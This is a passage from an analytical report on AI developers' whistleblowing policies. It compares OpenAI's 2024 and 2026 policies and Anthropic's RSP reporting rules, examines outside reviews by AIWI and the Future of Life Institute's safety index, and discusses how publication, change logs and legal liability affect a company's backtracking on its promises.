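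There is just as little sign that Anthropic copied OpenAI. In 2024, before OpenAI published anything, Anthropic announced that staff could report concerns about the RSP anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The version of its policy that the institute scored is dated 24 March 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI published its deadlines. The institute gave it no points for deadlines, although they are among the easiest clauses to copy. Ten weeks is a short time for a company to change a policy, so Anthropic may yet add deadlines.

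The law and learning are also hard to separate because companies' publications can shape the law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A practice can therefore start at one company, enter a statute and then reach all its competitors. Whistleblowing rules might spread in the same way, but SB 53's are less likely to have done so. When legislators passed the act, OpenAI's three-page policy was the only one from a leading developer that they could read in full, and the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that the act requires go well beyond it.

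Clauses that no law requires would be better evidence of copying. If Anthropic adopted a two-business-day deadline for acknowledging reports, or OpenAI began to protect reports to independent evaluators, copying would be the most natural explanation, especially if the wording matched. Changes at companies that SB 53 doesn't cover would also be better evidence, as would changes made between October 2024 and September 2025, when companies could read OpenAI's policy but SB 53 had not yet become law. Some developers may have improved their internal rules in that period after reading OpenAI's.

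Only the companies can show whether that happened, by releasing dated earlier versions of their policies or at least a list of changes. The table of contents in OpenAI's 2026 policy lists a "Revision History" on page nine, but the public copy has no such section.

### What happened when companies published codes of ethics

Corporate codes of ethics offer a longer record, because large American companies have published them for many years. In 2009 Forster, Loughran and McDonald compared the codes of S&P 500 companies with those of a sample of small firms. They found many identical sentences and a few codes almost identical throughout, although the SEC had said that codes should vary from company to company.

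So companies do end up with each other's wording when the documents are public. This doesn't prove that they learned anything, or even that they read one another's codes, since the same law firm may have drafted several of them. The researchers thought the pattern was consistent with pressure on smaller firms to conform. If the same happens in AI, publication may most help small developers that need a policy but have no compliance department. They would have to adapt what they copied. A start-up with 30 employees can't offer OpenAI's choice of reporting to Compliance, HR, Legal or a security team, and an anonymous reporter there may be easy to identify.

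The researchers were more critical of copied statements of values than of copied legal language, which often has to be the same. A whistleblowing policy consists mostly of rules and procedures, so repeated wording is a smaller problem. OpenAI's policy tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority, and that sentence would be just as useful if Google copied it word for word. A copied deadline, however, is less useful if the company has nobody to meet it.

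Companies may also imitate each other more when the law is vague. Before 2002, American companies could receive lighter sentences if they had an effective ethics programme, but the meaning of "effective" was unclear. Some management researchers argue that this kind of uncertainty encourages companies to copy one another. SB 53 creates similar uncertainty because it requires a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports without describing it in much detail. A cautious lawyer at another developer could treat OpenAI's or Anthropic's published policy as a guide to what counts as reasonable.

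Public attention can improve a document's tone more than its rules. Loughran and McDonald returned to the subject with the business ethicist James Otteson in a study of 350 S&P 500 firms. The Mendoza College of Business summarises the result as a trend towards more moral, "or at least moralized", corporate governance. Whistleblowing policies can moralise too. OpenAI's policy has several paragraphs on how much the company values debate, including one that asks employees who disagree with a decision to "pause and reflect" on whether colleagues made it with good intent. A rival would do better to copy the policy's deadlines and leave that passage out, because an employee could read it as advice not to report.

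Publication can also weaken policies, because a company that promises more than its competitors may learn from their policies that it could safely promise less. Something similar has happened with safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Pausing is far more expensive than answering a whistleblower within two days, so companies have much less reason to follow each other in weakening whistleblowing policies. No AI company is known to have cut a whistleblowing protection because a rival lacked it.

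### Sharing policies privately instead

Companies could learn from each other without showing anything to the public. American nuclear operators have done this for decades. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other plants. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives of member companies learn how their plants compare. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the nuclear regulator to refuse a campaign group's request for some of the institute's reports.

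Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the following decades. The regulator had also tightened its rules after the accident, so peer review doesn't account for the whole decline. Still, the experience suggests that companies can learn a great deal from each other in private, and perhaps speak more frankly about their failures than in public.

AI companies would find it harder to copy this arrangement. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies that had little to lose by helping one another, and another serious accident could have ended public support for the whole industry. A federal regulator could also shut down a plant if its owner ignored a serious safety problem. AI developers compete directly for customers and staff, and no federal agency has comparable powers over how they treat employees who report concerns. American antitrust law also gives competing employers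 reason to be careful about privately discussing terms of employment.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be an obvious place to start exchanging whistleblowing policies, because its members already have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not. The exchange would therefore leave out several of the companies that have shown the least evidence of whistleblowing policies.

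A new standards body could also write a model whistleblowing policy. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. There is no public sign that the companies have discussed a model whistleblowing policy.

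Employees can read another company's published policy without the risks of informal contact with its staff. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers in the disputed OpenAI firings, says he had worked with the company's executives and board to broker an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning understandable. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Koch. Whatever the reasons for the firings, other employees may now hesitate to discuss even harmless internal documents with outsiders.

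The Future of Life Institute's company survey is a middle ground between secrecy and publication. Companies answer detailed questions about policies they keep private, and the institute publishes the answers side by side. In 2026, Google's unpublished policy scored 5.6 out of ten, slightly above the 5.4 for OpenAI's published one. Google was also the only company to earn any points for letting a whistleblower appeal the outcome of an investigation. OpenAI can see that Google's appeal provision is worth copying, but can't read it to find out who hears an appeal or how long an employee has to make one.

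Scores can also mislead a company. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way contact, although the policy explicitly offers it through the hotline. It gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, although AIWI could not find one in the same document. A rival working only from the scores would miss a useful clause and look for one that may not exist. Because OpenAI's policy is public, the rival can check the scores against the text.

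Private exchange is most useful for information that policies don't contain, such as why a report went to the wrong team or how an investigator accidentally revealed someone's identity. Companies have good reasons to keep such cases confidential. California will provide a limited public substitute from January 2027, when its attorney general must start publishing anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports from employees of AI companies that the office has reviewed. Exchanging the policies themselves privately has few advantages over posting them on a web page. A private exchange would take more work to organise and reach fewer companies, and employees couldn't use it to ask for better terms.

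## How outsiders review a policy, published or not

Publication should also let people outside a company find the weak points in its policy and press for changes. AIWI says it can assess a company's system only once the policy is public. But the Future of Life Institute has been grading unpublished policies since July 2025, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Both organisations have reviewed OpenAI's policy, and the institute graded Anthropic's rules before and after the company published some of them. Comparing the results shows fairly well what a reviewer gains from having the text.

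### How a review works

A reviewer first needs a standard to judge the policy against. AIWI recommends Transparency International's best practice principles, ISO 37002 and the 2022 guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses. The EU's Whistleblower Directive can also serve this purpose.

The choice of standard affects what a reviewer looks for. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored ISO 37002 on the same scale it uses to score companies. The standard received ten out of ten for acknowledging a report within seven days, but only four for letting a whistleblower appeal and three for protecting one who goes to the media. The EU directive protects people who go to the media in some circumstances. If a company's policy lacks this protection, a reviewer working from ISO 37002 might barely mention it, while one working from the directive would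 treat it as a serious gap. The ICC guidelines encourage companies to publish figures on how well their systems work, so a reviewer who uses them will also look for those figures.

Next, the reviewer compares the policy with the standard clause by clause. Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, for example, people who gave their name and contact details might receive feedback "as appropriate", and the policy offered no feedback to people who stayed anonymous. The EU directive sets deadlines for acknowledging a report and for giving feedback, so the reviewer recommends adding both deadlines to the policy. Much of a review is this kind of comparison, which needs little more than the text and a checklist.

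Some clauses are harder to judge because their effect depends on something outside the policy. In its published policy on RSP breaches, Anthropic says it considers internal reports of a breach legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not tell which law or contract Anthropic had in mind, and decided to ask before publishing a detailed commentary. The answer matters because an employee may be able to sue over a contractual promise, but probably not over the company's opinion of the law.

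A careful reviewer sends the findings to the company before publishing them, so that the company can correct mistakes and describe any practices the policy leaves out. AIWI did this with its review of OpenAI's 2024 policy and promised to do the same with a full evaluation of the 2026 version.

### AIWI's review of OpenAI's 2024 policy

AIWI judged OpenAI's three-page policy against Transparency International's principles and the EU directive. It also used data from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index to compare the policy with what OpenAI had reported about its internal practices. Six experts contributed to the analysis and reviewed it:

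- Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor at EDHEC Business School and the convenor for ISO 37002
- Jennifer Gibson, co-founder of Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the tech industry
- Kosmas Zittel and Detlev Böttcher of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German nonprofit that hosts AIWI
- Ashley Gjøvik, a former Apple employee who, according to AIWI, faced retaliation for reporting internally
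- Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer who specialises in wrongful termination

These people know the subject well, but as a group they lean towards the whistleblower's side. AIWI's descriptions of them don't mention anyone who has run a reporting system inside a company. Someone with that experience might have pointed out which recommendations would be hard to carry out, such as setting a fixed deadline for a difficult technical investigation.

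The review credited OpenAI with several strengths. Anyone could read the policy, staff had a choice of channels, and the hotline allowed anonymous two-way contact. The policy covered contractors as well as employees, and breaches of the staff handbook as well as the law. It also threatened discipline for anyone who retaliated and mentioned the federal agencies that receive reports.

AIWI then listed seven problems that it thought would probably deter well-informed insiders from using the system for safety concerns. The table compares each with the 2026 policy.

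| Problem in the 2024 policy, according to AIWI | Position under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| The Legal team controls the process, although its main duty is to protect the company | Compliance coordinates the process, but its independence from Legal, HR and executives is unclear |
| No independent oversight, and no sign that the board is accountable for the system | Some safety concerns can reach a board committee, but nothing describes who oversees the system |
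| No monitoring of the system and no public reporting on how well it works | No change |
| No commitment to keep the reporter informed | Deadlines for misconduct reports, and notice of when a safety review has ended |
| At-will employment terms probably override the protections | No change |
| Unclear which reports lead to an independent investigation | A separate category and process for AI safety concerns |
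| No explanation of who can learn a reporter's identity | A "need-to-know" rule for everyone, with a consent requirement only in the EU |

The confusion over investigations mattered most for AI safety. OpenAI's 2024 policy treated product launches as business decisions, and OpenAI referred concerns about such decisions to the team responsible for the subject. An engineer's concern that a model was too dangerous to release could therefore go to the people releasing it.

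AIWI's criticism of the Legal team is harder to confirm from the policy. OpenAI let staff report to a manager, HR, Legal or the hotline. It assigned misconduct reports to unnamed "dedicated functions" and directed questions about the policy to Legal. This suggests that the lawyers had a large role, but not that they controlled every case. Transformer made a similar criticism, so AIWI and the journalist may both have known more about how OpenAI ran the system. Because the policy is public, anyone can check the criticism against it.

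AIWI also cautioned that the problems it found were not evidence that OpenAI's system was weaker than its competitors'. It added that the competitors' failure to publish their policies made it unlikely that their systems were stronger. This inference has some merit, because a company with an excellent policy has a reason to publish it. But companies also keep documents private out of legal caution or habit, so not publishing is weak evidence about a policy's quality.

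In its preliminary assessment of the 2026 policy, AIWI found that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. This count overstates the progress because it combines full and partial fixes. According to AIWI, OpenAI only partly solved two of those three critical problems (the Legal team's role and the confusing scope). AIWI treats the third, communication with the whistleblower, as solved, although the new deadlines don't cover safety concerns. The count also leaves out a few provisions that OpenAI dropped or narrowed in the same revision.

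AIWI found continuing gaps in enforceability, independence, appeals, confidentiality and monitoring. One of the less obvious gaps is that OpenAI doesn't promise to waive attorney-client privilege for discussions of reports and investigations. The privilege lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers out of court, so an employee who sued over retaliation might be unable to see what OpenAI's lawyers and managers had written about their report.

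### Whether the review changed OpenAI's policy

OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when AIWI's findings arrived. If so, the review didn't cause the revision, but it could still have influenced the wording, because the two organisations discussed the findings afterwards.

Any such influence must have come from private conversations, because AIWI published its evaluation of OpenAI's 2024 policy on 27 January 2026, 15 days after the date on the policy that replaced it.

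OpenAI also had other reasons to make the same changes. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute publicly gave it zero both for acknowledging reports promptly and for telling whistleblowers what had happened, and it repeated both scores that winter. OpenAI then added deadlines for both. Transformer had publicly criticised the Legal team's conflict of interest before Compliance took over the central role. OpenAI's lawyers could also read the EU directive and ISO 37002. Two competent teams working from these documents would agree on many changes without speaking to each other, so an overlap of eight recommendations is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

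OpenAI's new check for retaliation after some cases close is the change most likely to reflect AIWI's influence. SB 53 doesn't require it, and AIWI had warned about the harm of leaving reporters without any communication. Still, OpenAI could have had the idea itself. A draft from before AIWI sent its findings would settle the question, but only OpenAI could release one.

AIWI has a stronger claim to have given employees an expert reading of the policy. An OpenAI employee can learn from the review, without asking anyone at the company, that the policy offers no appeal and creates no clear right to sue. AIWI also advises insiders to check their contracts for terms that let the company take back equity, and to see an independent lawyer before they report a serious concern. This information is useful even if OpenAI ignores every recommendation, but there is no evidence on how many employees have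 read it.

OpenAI could have got much the same private feedback by sending AIWI an unpublished policy. But AIWI would then have needed OpenAI's permission to review it, and probably to quote it. Employees and journalists would have had to trust AIWI's description.

### How the AI Safety Index grades policies

The Future of Life Institute reviews companies for its *AI Safety Index* even if they haven't published their whistleblowing policies. It collects whatever is public, such as codes of conduct and safety frameworks, and sends each company a survey. The 2026 survey had 16 questions on whistleblowing, mostly multiple choice. Five of the nine companies returned it, though two of them, Google and Z.ai, skipped most of the whistleblowing questions by answering that nothing had changed since the previous year.

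The institute then scores each company from zero to ten on 29 measures and gives zero where it has no information. The measures fall into five groups:

- eight on reporting channels and who can use them
- seven on protecting the reporter
- five on investigations
- five on running and checking the system
- four on AI safety

The overall score is the average of the five group averages, so each measure on AI safety counts twice as much as each measure on reporting channels.

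A panel of experts sets the letter grades that news reports tend to quote. The panel sees these scores alongside evidence on the company's structure, the openness of its policy and its treatment of past whistleblowers, then grades the company's governance as a whole. Each expert decides how much weight to give each part. In 2026 Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, although their whistleblowing policies scored almost the same.

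The index and AIWI's reviews are not fully independent. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies and used the index's data in its review of OpenAI. In *Call on AI Companies*, it also recommended the institute's measures as a guide to what a good policy contains. When the institute and AIWI agree that a policy lacks an appeal process, they may simply be using similar checklists.

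A checklist also misses useful features that nobody thought to include. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that in February 2026 it gave staff a revised RSP policy that lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help an employee who is unsure whether a problem is serious enough to report. None of the 29 measures covers it, so Anthropic gets no credit for it.

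### What the scores show

The table gives each company's average in the three editions of the Future of Life Institute's scores that covered whistleblowing policies (summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026).

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
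| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not scored | not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ISO 37002 | 8.35 | not scored | not scored |

In summer 2025 every company scored far below the ISO benchmark. The institute left the AI safety group out of the benchmark, so the comparison isn't exact. Leaving that group out of OpenAI's average would lower it from 3.56 to about 3.4, which hardly changes the gap.

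The scores rose quickly after that, mainly because companies told the institute more. Google's average more than tripled in a few months without Google publishing a policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from that summer, only OpenAI and xAI described their whistleblowing systems. By winter Google and Anthropic had described theirs too. Meta's average more than doubled in 2026 after it answered the survey, even though the institute has strongly criticised Meta's record on dissent. A low score can therefore mean that a company's policy is poor, or only that the institute knows very little about it.

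Some of the changes seem to come from the grading itself. OpenAI had the same policy in both 2025 editions and answered both surveys, yet its average rose from 3.56 to 4.8. One reason is that its score for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids rose from two to ten. The 2024 policy has no such list. When the Future of Life Institute asked about this in its winter survey, OpenAI replied that the law already treats acts such as dismissal and demotion as retaliation. That may be true, but the measure is whether the policy gives specific examples. xAI also answered both surveys, and its average fell by more than half.

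Google's scores are even harder to explain. In 2026 the company told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year, but its scores changed on 11 of the 29 measures. Its score for confidentiality rose from two to eight, while its score for anonymous two-way contact fell from ten to zero. The institute may have found new evidence elsewhere or read the old answers differently.

The 2026 table also seems to contain an arithmetical mistake. The Future of Life Institute gave Google ten on each of the four AI safety measures but a group average of nine, the same as Google's group score the previous winter. With the correct average, Google's overall score would be about 5.8, and it would overtake Anthropic for first place. Differences of a few tenths between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore mean very little. The much larger gap between these companies and Mistral or DeepSeek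 is meaningful, but it largely reflects how much each company has disclosed.

Google's result was very different in another ranking. AIWI cites an evaluation of the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. Both results could be fair, since the Dutch evaluation compared Google with companies in many industries and may have used different evidence. Without seeing the policy, outsiders have no good way to tell which is more accurate.

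### Checking OpenAI's answers against its policy

The survey's biggest weakness is that the Future of Life Institute can't independently verify companies' claims, which the institute itself calls a significant limitation. But where a company has published its policy, anyone can compare its claims with the text.

In its winter 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether each company's policy explicitly protects employees who go to outside parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups. The survey listed six conditions, including an imminent risk of serious harm and a missed deadline in the internal investigation. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "Full", which means broad protection under all six. But OpenAI's 2024 policy protects only reports to government agencies. It doesn't mention journalists or civil-society groups and lists leaks as something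 staff should report. An employee who relied on the survey answer and called a journalist could have been in serious trouble.

OpenAI disclosed this limit in a note to its answer, which quoted the clause on government agencies. The question was also badly designed, because it didn't separate who may receive a disclosure from when an employee may make one. OpenAI lets staff go to a government agency at any time, so "Full" is correct for regulators. The weaker option, "Limited", was for companies that protect outside disclosure only under certain conditions, which didn't describe OpenAI's policy either.

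The institute's grading added to the confusion. In summer 2025 it gave OpenAI's policy zero for protecting people who go to the media, and in winter 2025 it gave the same policy ten, although the policy's text supports the earlier score.

OpenAI gave the same answer in the 2026 survey, with the same note. The words it quoted match the 2024 policy but differ slightly from the new one, so OpenAI had probably reused its old answer. By then OpenAI had added its European appendix, which covers disclosures to the media. The institute lowered the score from ten to five. Five is a reasonable mark for a protection that applies only in Europe and only in limited circumstances, but OpenAI's score halved after its policy improved.

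Another answer is also misleading, and could affect more people. OpenAI told the institute in both surveys that its ban on retaliation covers negative performance reviews. But the 2026 policy makes an exception for feedback and performance management, so the answer fits the policy only if OpenAI counts just dishonest reviews as retaliation. An employee who had read only the survey would expect much more protection from a bad review than the policy gives.

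OpenAI's claim about deadlines has a similar problem. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and provides updates within 30, and the institute gave it full marks for both. The policy supports that claim only for reports of misconduct, although an AI safety index would cover deadlines mainly because of AI safety concerns.

The survey can also fill gaps in a policy. For example, OpenAI's 2026 policy leaves open whether the experts who help review safety concerns are its own employees. OpenAI said in the survey that its whistleblowing staff can consult internal AI experts while keeping case details confidential. It did not select the options for standing agreements with outside consultants or a budget to hire outside AI experts without management's approval. The experts are therefore probably OpenAI employees.

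### Checking Anthropic's and Google's answers

Anthropic completed the winter 2025 survey before it had published any whistleblowing policy. It told the Future of Life Institute that its policy included a documented procedure for investigating retaliation complaints. The survey listed designated investigators, timelines, standards of evidence and appeal rights as examples of what such a procedure includes. A documented procedure would be a valuable protection because a company that investigates retaliation informally can easily side with the accused manager.

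The policy Anthropic published soon afterwards doesn't clearly support the claim. It bans retaliation, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave it no points for deadlines or for a right to appeal. Those criteria cover investigations in general, so Anthropic may still have a separate procedure for retaliation.

Anthropic may well have that procedure in its broader internal policy, and it could have been describing that policy in the earlier survey. In what appears to be its 2026 answer to the same question, Anthropic no longer claims to have a documented procedure and mentions only discipline for people who retaliate. It could have corrected a mistake, or it could have been answering about the RSP policy this time. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the broader policy, or just the section on retaliation.

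Outsiders can't check Google's answers this way. When asked in the survey for a public whistleblowing policy, Google linked to its code of conduct and said it also had several internal policies on the subject. The code covers few of the survey's topics, which include how Google investigates a report.

In the winter 2025 survey, Google said that it acknowledges a report within seven days, provides updates within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. It added that reporters can go to its leadership and to regulators if it misses these deadlines. OpenAI promises much less, with no deadline for a final outcome. Yet the institute gave Google zero for acknowledging reports and two for feedback, that winter and again in 2026. Either the graders overlooked Google's answer or they had a reason to doubt it, and a reader can't tell which without seeing the policy.

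Outsiders can still compare Google's answers with one another. Like OpenAI, Google claimed full protection for outside disclosure when answering a question that mentioned journalists. But in its survey answer about employment and severance agreements, Google said that some of its clauses limit public disclosure, though not reports inside the company or to regulators. A whistleblowing policy can override such clauses, so the answers don't necessarily conflict. An employee thinking of talking to a journalist would need to see the wording of both the policy and the agreement.

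In both winter 2025 and summer 2026, the institute gave Google ten out of ten for protecting people who go to the media, based on a survey answer that nobody outside the company could test. Anthropic also received ten in winter for a similar answer, but its score fell to zero in 2026, after it had published its RSP policy and the graders could read the text.

This gives companies a small incentive to keep their policies private. If Google published its policy and its accessibility score rose from two to ten, its average would rise by 0.2. If its media disclosure score then fell from ten to zero, as Anthropic's did, its average would fall by about 0.3. The incentive is weak because the experts on the panel also see a separate assessment of each company's openness. Anthropic's average also rose by a full point in the edition after it published its policy, because the institute gave it credit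 for other parts of the policy.

The institute could largely remove this incentive by asking companies to quote the clause that supports each answer. Google would then have to quote its clause on journalists or accept a lower score, but it could still keep the rest of its policy private.

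## How publication makes backtracking visible and costly

A company can rewrite its whistleblowing policy at any time, so employees can't infer much about next year's policy from a favourable review of this year's. Supporters of publication argue that outsiders who have the old text can notice when a company weakens its policy, and that a company may decide not to weaken it if it expects them to object. The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly good evidence of whether outsiders can spot changes. Deterrence is much harder to test, because outsiders can't see which clauses a company considered dropping but kept. The closest test comes from a different document, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from which the company removed its best-known promise in February 2026.

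### What OpenAI dropped in its 2026 revision

OpenAI's January 2026 revision mostly strengthened its policy by adding deadlines, a definition of retaliation and a separate route for AI safety concerns. It also added protection for staff who refuse to take part in misconduct and removed a request that staff not investigate concerns themselves. But comparing the two texts shows that five protections became weaker or disappeared.

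| Subject | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Staff may not seek out the identity of someone who reports anonymously through the hotline | No such ban; OpenAI says it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify a reporter |
| Breaches of AI safety policies | Any breach is a concern to report, whether or not anyone intended it | A breach of company policy counts as misconduct only if it is intentional |
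| Reports that prove wrong | Protection applies even if the concern turns out to be unsubstantiated | Protection requires a "reasonable belief", with no mention of unsubstantiated reports |
| The board's audit committee | Certain categories of concern go directly to the committee | OpenAI "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are |
| Documents | Staff may give documents to government agencies | Staff may report to government agencies, with no mention of documents |

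The ban on seeking out anonymous reporters appears nowhere in the 13 pages, including the appendix for individual countries. OpenAI's statement about metadata deals with a different risk, because a manager rarely needs metadata to guess who complained that a particular team had skipped a particular test. The manager can ask around or recognise someone's writing style, which the 2024 policy prohibited. OpenAI still promises to respect anonymity when it reviews safety concerns. An employee could also argue that hunting for a reporter is retaliation, since the new definition includes adverse acts meant to discourage people from speaking up. But the employee would have to win that argument, whereas the old one-sentence rule left little to dispute.

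The change may well have happened by accident during redrafting. Whoever wrote the new text could have thought that the metadata sentence offered stronger protection. If so, OpenAI would lose almost nothing by restoring the ban.

The new Compliance review helps an engineer who thinks a launch is too risky, but one who finds that a team accidentally broke a safety policy may be worse off. In 2024 OpenAI listed such breaches alongside fraud and security violations, and promised a "fair, accurate, and timely investigation process" for misconduct. Under the 2026 policy, the same report would probably get only the Compliance review, which is not a formal investigation.

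The missing reference to documents matters because a regulator can do little with an unsupported allegation. OpenAI now lists taking company documents outside its IT system as a form of theft, "unless protected by law". The law often protects employees who give evidence to an agency, so their legal position may not have changed. But employees could see from the 2024 policy that OpenAI did not forbid handing over documents, while under the 2026 policy they have to know the law or ask a lawyer.

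AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy in detail, but its preliminary assessment of the revision mentioned none of these five losses, though it did criticise the confidentiality rules in general. It may still raise them in the fuller evaluation it has promised. Software that compares documents would not have helped much, because OpenAI rewrote nearly every sentence. Someone has to check whether each promise in the old policy appears in the new one.

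### What Anthropic changed in early 2026

Anthropic's revision of its rules for reporting RSP breaches is less worrying. The Future of Life Institute gives two dates for the revision because, according to Anthropic's public change log (2026), the company released it to staff in February and posted it online on 24 March. Anthropic allowed informal questions about possible breaches, expanded the reporting channels, made updates to the board quarterly and added a change log to the policy.

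Some of these promises also appear in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. An earlier version let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff can now choose between at least two recipients, including an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Quarterly updates to the board must cover every report of a possible breach, including those Anthropic could not substantiate, so managers cannot keep a complaint from the board by dismissing it.

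Anthropic states that an informal conversation does not trigger an investigation. This is sensible, since people ask more questions when a question doesn't open a case against a colleague. The drawback is that an employee could believe they had reported a breach when the company thought they had only asked about one. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring whoever takes the question to tell the employee whether it counts as a report.

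The delay before publication is a bigger problem for anyone tracking the policy. For between three and seven weeks, Anthropic's staff were under new rules while the public was still reading the old ones. The delay did little harm this time because the new rules were mostly better. If a company weakened its policy and waited as long to publish the new text, a job candidate could accept an offer relying on a protection that no longer existed.

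### Silent edits, archives and change logs

A company can replace a document at the same web address without leaving any trace of the old one on its website. Outsiders then depend on someone having kept a copy. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves many web pages automatically, but its copies of a little-visited page can be months apart. They may show that a clause disappeared between March and August without showing whether it was still in force when an employee filed a report in June.

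Anthropic makes changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) easy to track. Its log links to every version since September 2023 and includes marked-up copies showing the changes for some of them. Version 3.0 requires the company to publish each new version by the date it takes effect and to record how it differs from the last. Anthropic (2024) also preserved a dated copy of its web page on voluntary commitments. However, the publication requirement covers only the RSP, and the log does not list past versions of the whistleblowing policy.

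Even a conscientious change log is the company's own summary of what it changed. When Anthropic released version 2.1 of the RSP in March 2025, it announced on its website a new commitment to reconsider its danger thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The website did not mention that Anthropic had also dropped an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That change appeared in the change log inside the RSP.

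Version 3.0, the most important revision, dropped the promise to pause, yet it had the least detailed log entry. The entry consists of two sentences and a link, whereas Anthropic described the changes in version 2.0, from October 2024, at length. The link does lead to a long explanation. The website offers no marked-up copy of version 3.0, but a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable.

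When a company rewrites its policy, it would work better to publish a table that lists each commitment in the previous version and states whether the company has kept, changed or dropped it. Whistleblowing policies are short enough to make this easy, and OpenAI's lawyers could probably have done it for the company's three-page 2024 policy in an afternoon. They would have had to mark the ban on seeking out people who report anonymously as "dropped", which might have led someone to restore it.

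### When a public promise binds

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how people gain by making it harder to change their minds. One of his examples was a government that makes public statements before a negotiation so that voters will punish it for any concession. Publishing a policy could work similarly, because employees, regulators and journalists could punish a company for backtracking.

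Suppose a company is considering whether to drop a promise. Let K be the cost of keeping it, and S the cost of dropping it even if no outsider notices, such as resentment among staff. Let B be the additional cost if outsiders do notice, and p the probability that they will. A company that considers only these costs keeps its promise if

S + p × B > K

Publication raises p because outsiders can compare versions. It may also raise B, since a company looks worse when it goes back on something it told the public. It does not change K. The figures below are invented to illustrate the inequality.

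| Promise | S | p | B | S + p × B | K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day deadline, private policy | $50,000 | 5% | $1 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | Drop it |
| 30-day deadline, public policy that outsiders check | $50,000 | 50% | $1 million | $550,000 | $200,000 | Keep it |
| 30-day deadline, public policy that few people check | $50,000 | 10% | $1 million | $150,000 | $200,000 | Drop it |
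| Pausing development, public pledge | $200 million | 100% | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $5 billion | Drop it |

In this example, publication protects the deadline only if the chance of discovery is above 15%. OpenAI's missing ban suggests that the chance can be low even for a public document that experts read. In the last row, everyone notices, but the company drops the promise anyway because keeping it is too burdensome.

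The inequality leaves out a good deal. Some executives keep promises because they think they should, and the manager who wants to remove an inconvenient clause may not be the one who has to answer journalists' questions about it.

The pressure against backtracking also starts too late, because a company first has to decide what to promise. If its lawyers expect criticism for any retreat, they have a reason to write "may" instead of "will" from the start. OpenAI, for example, only aims to acknowledge reports within two days, and it "may" check later for retaliation. The text doesn't show whether OpenAI would have made firmer promises in a private document, but the public can't easily catch it breaking promises worded this loosely.

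### What the law adds to the cost

Breaking a published promise could also have legal consequences, but these are small for most whistleblowing policies, mainly because the relevant laws protect consumers and investors or let employers change their own rules.

Courts in many American states will treat a clear promise in a staff handbook as part of the employment contract unless the employer has disclaimed it, which AIWI warns technology companies usually do. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also lets employers withdraw such promises. The telephone company Pacific Bell ended a policy of finding other jobs for managers whose positions it eliminated. The state's Supreme Court ruled in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it doesn't take away benefits staff have already earned. An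 AI company could probably withdraw a promise about future reports on the same terms. Someone who had already reported in reliance on the promise would have a better case for enforcing it.

Publication can help an employee prove what the employer promised, although it does not create a contract. An employee who loses their job usually loses access to the company intranet too. If the policy was public, they or their lawyer can still find the version that applied on the day they reported.

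Consumer law applies more directly to public statements. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about something likely to affect their choices, and it has often done so over privacy policies. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics", which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information. Gateway rented it out anyway, then rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The company had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from renting out the information.

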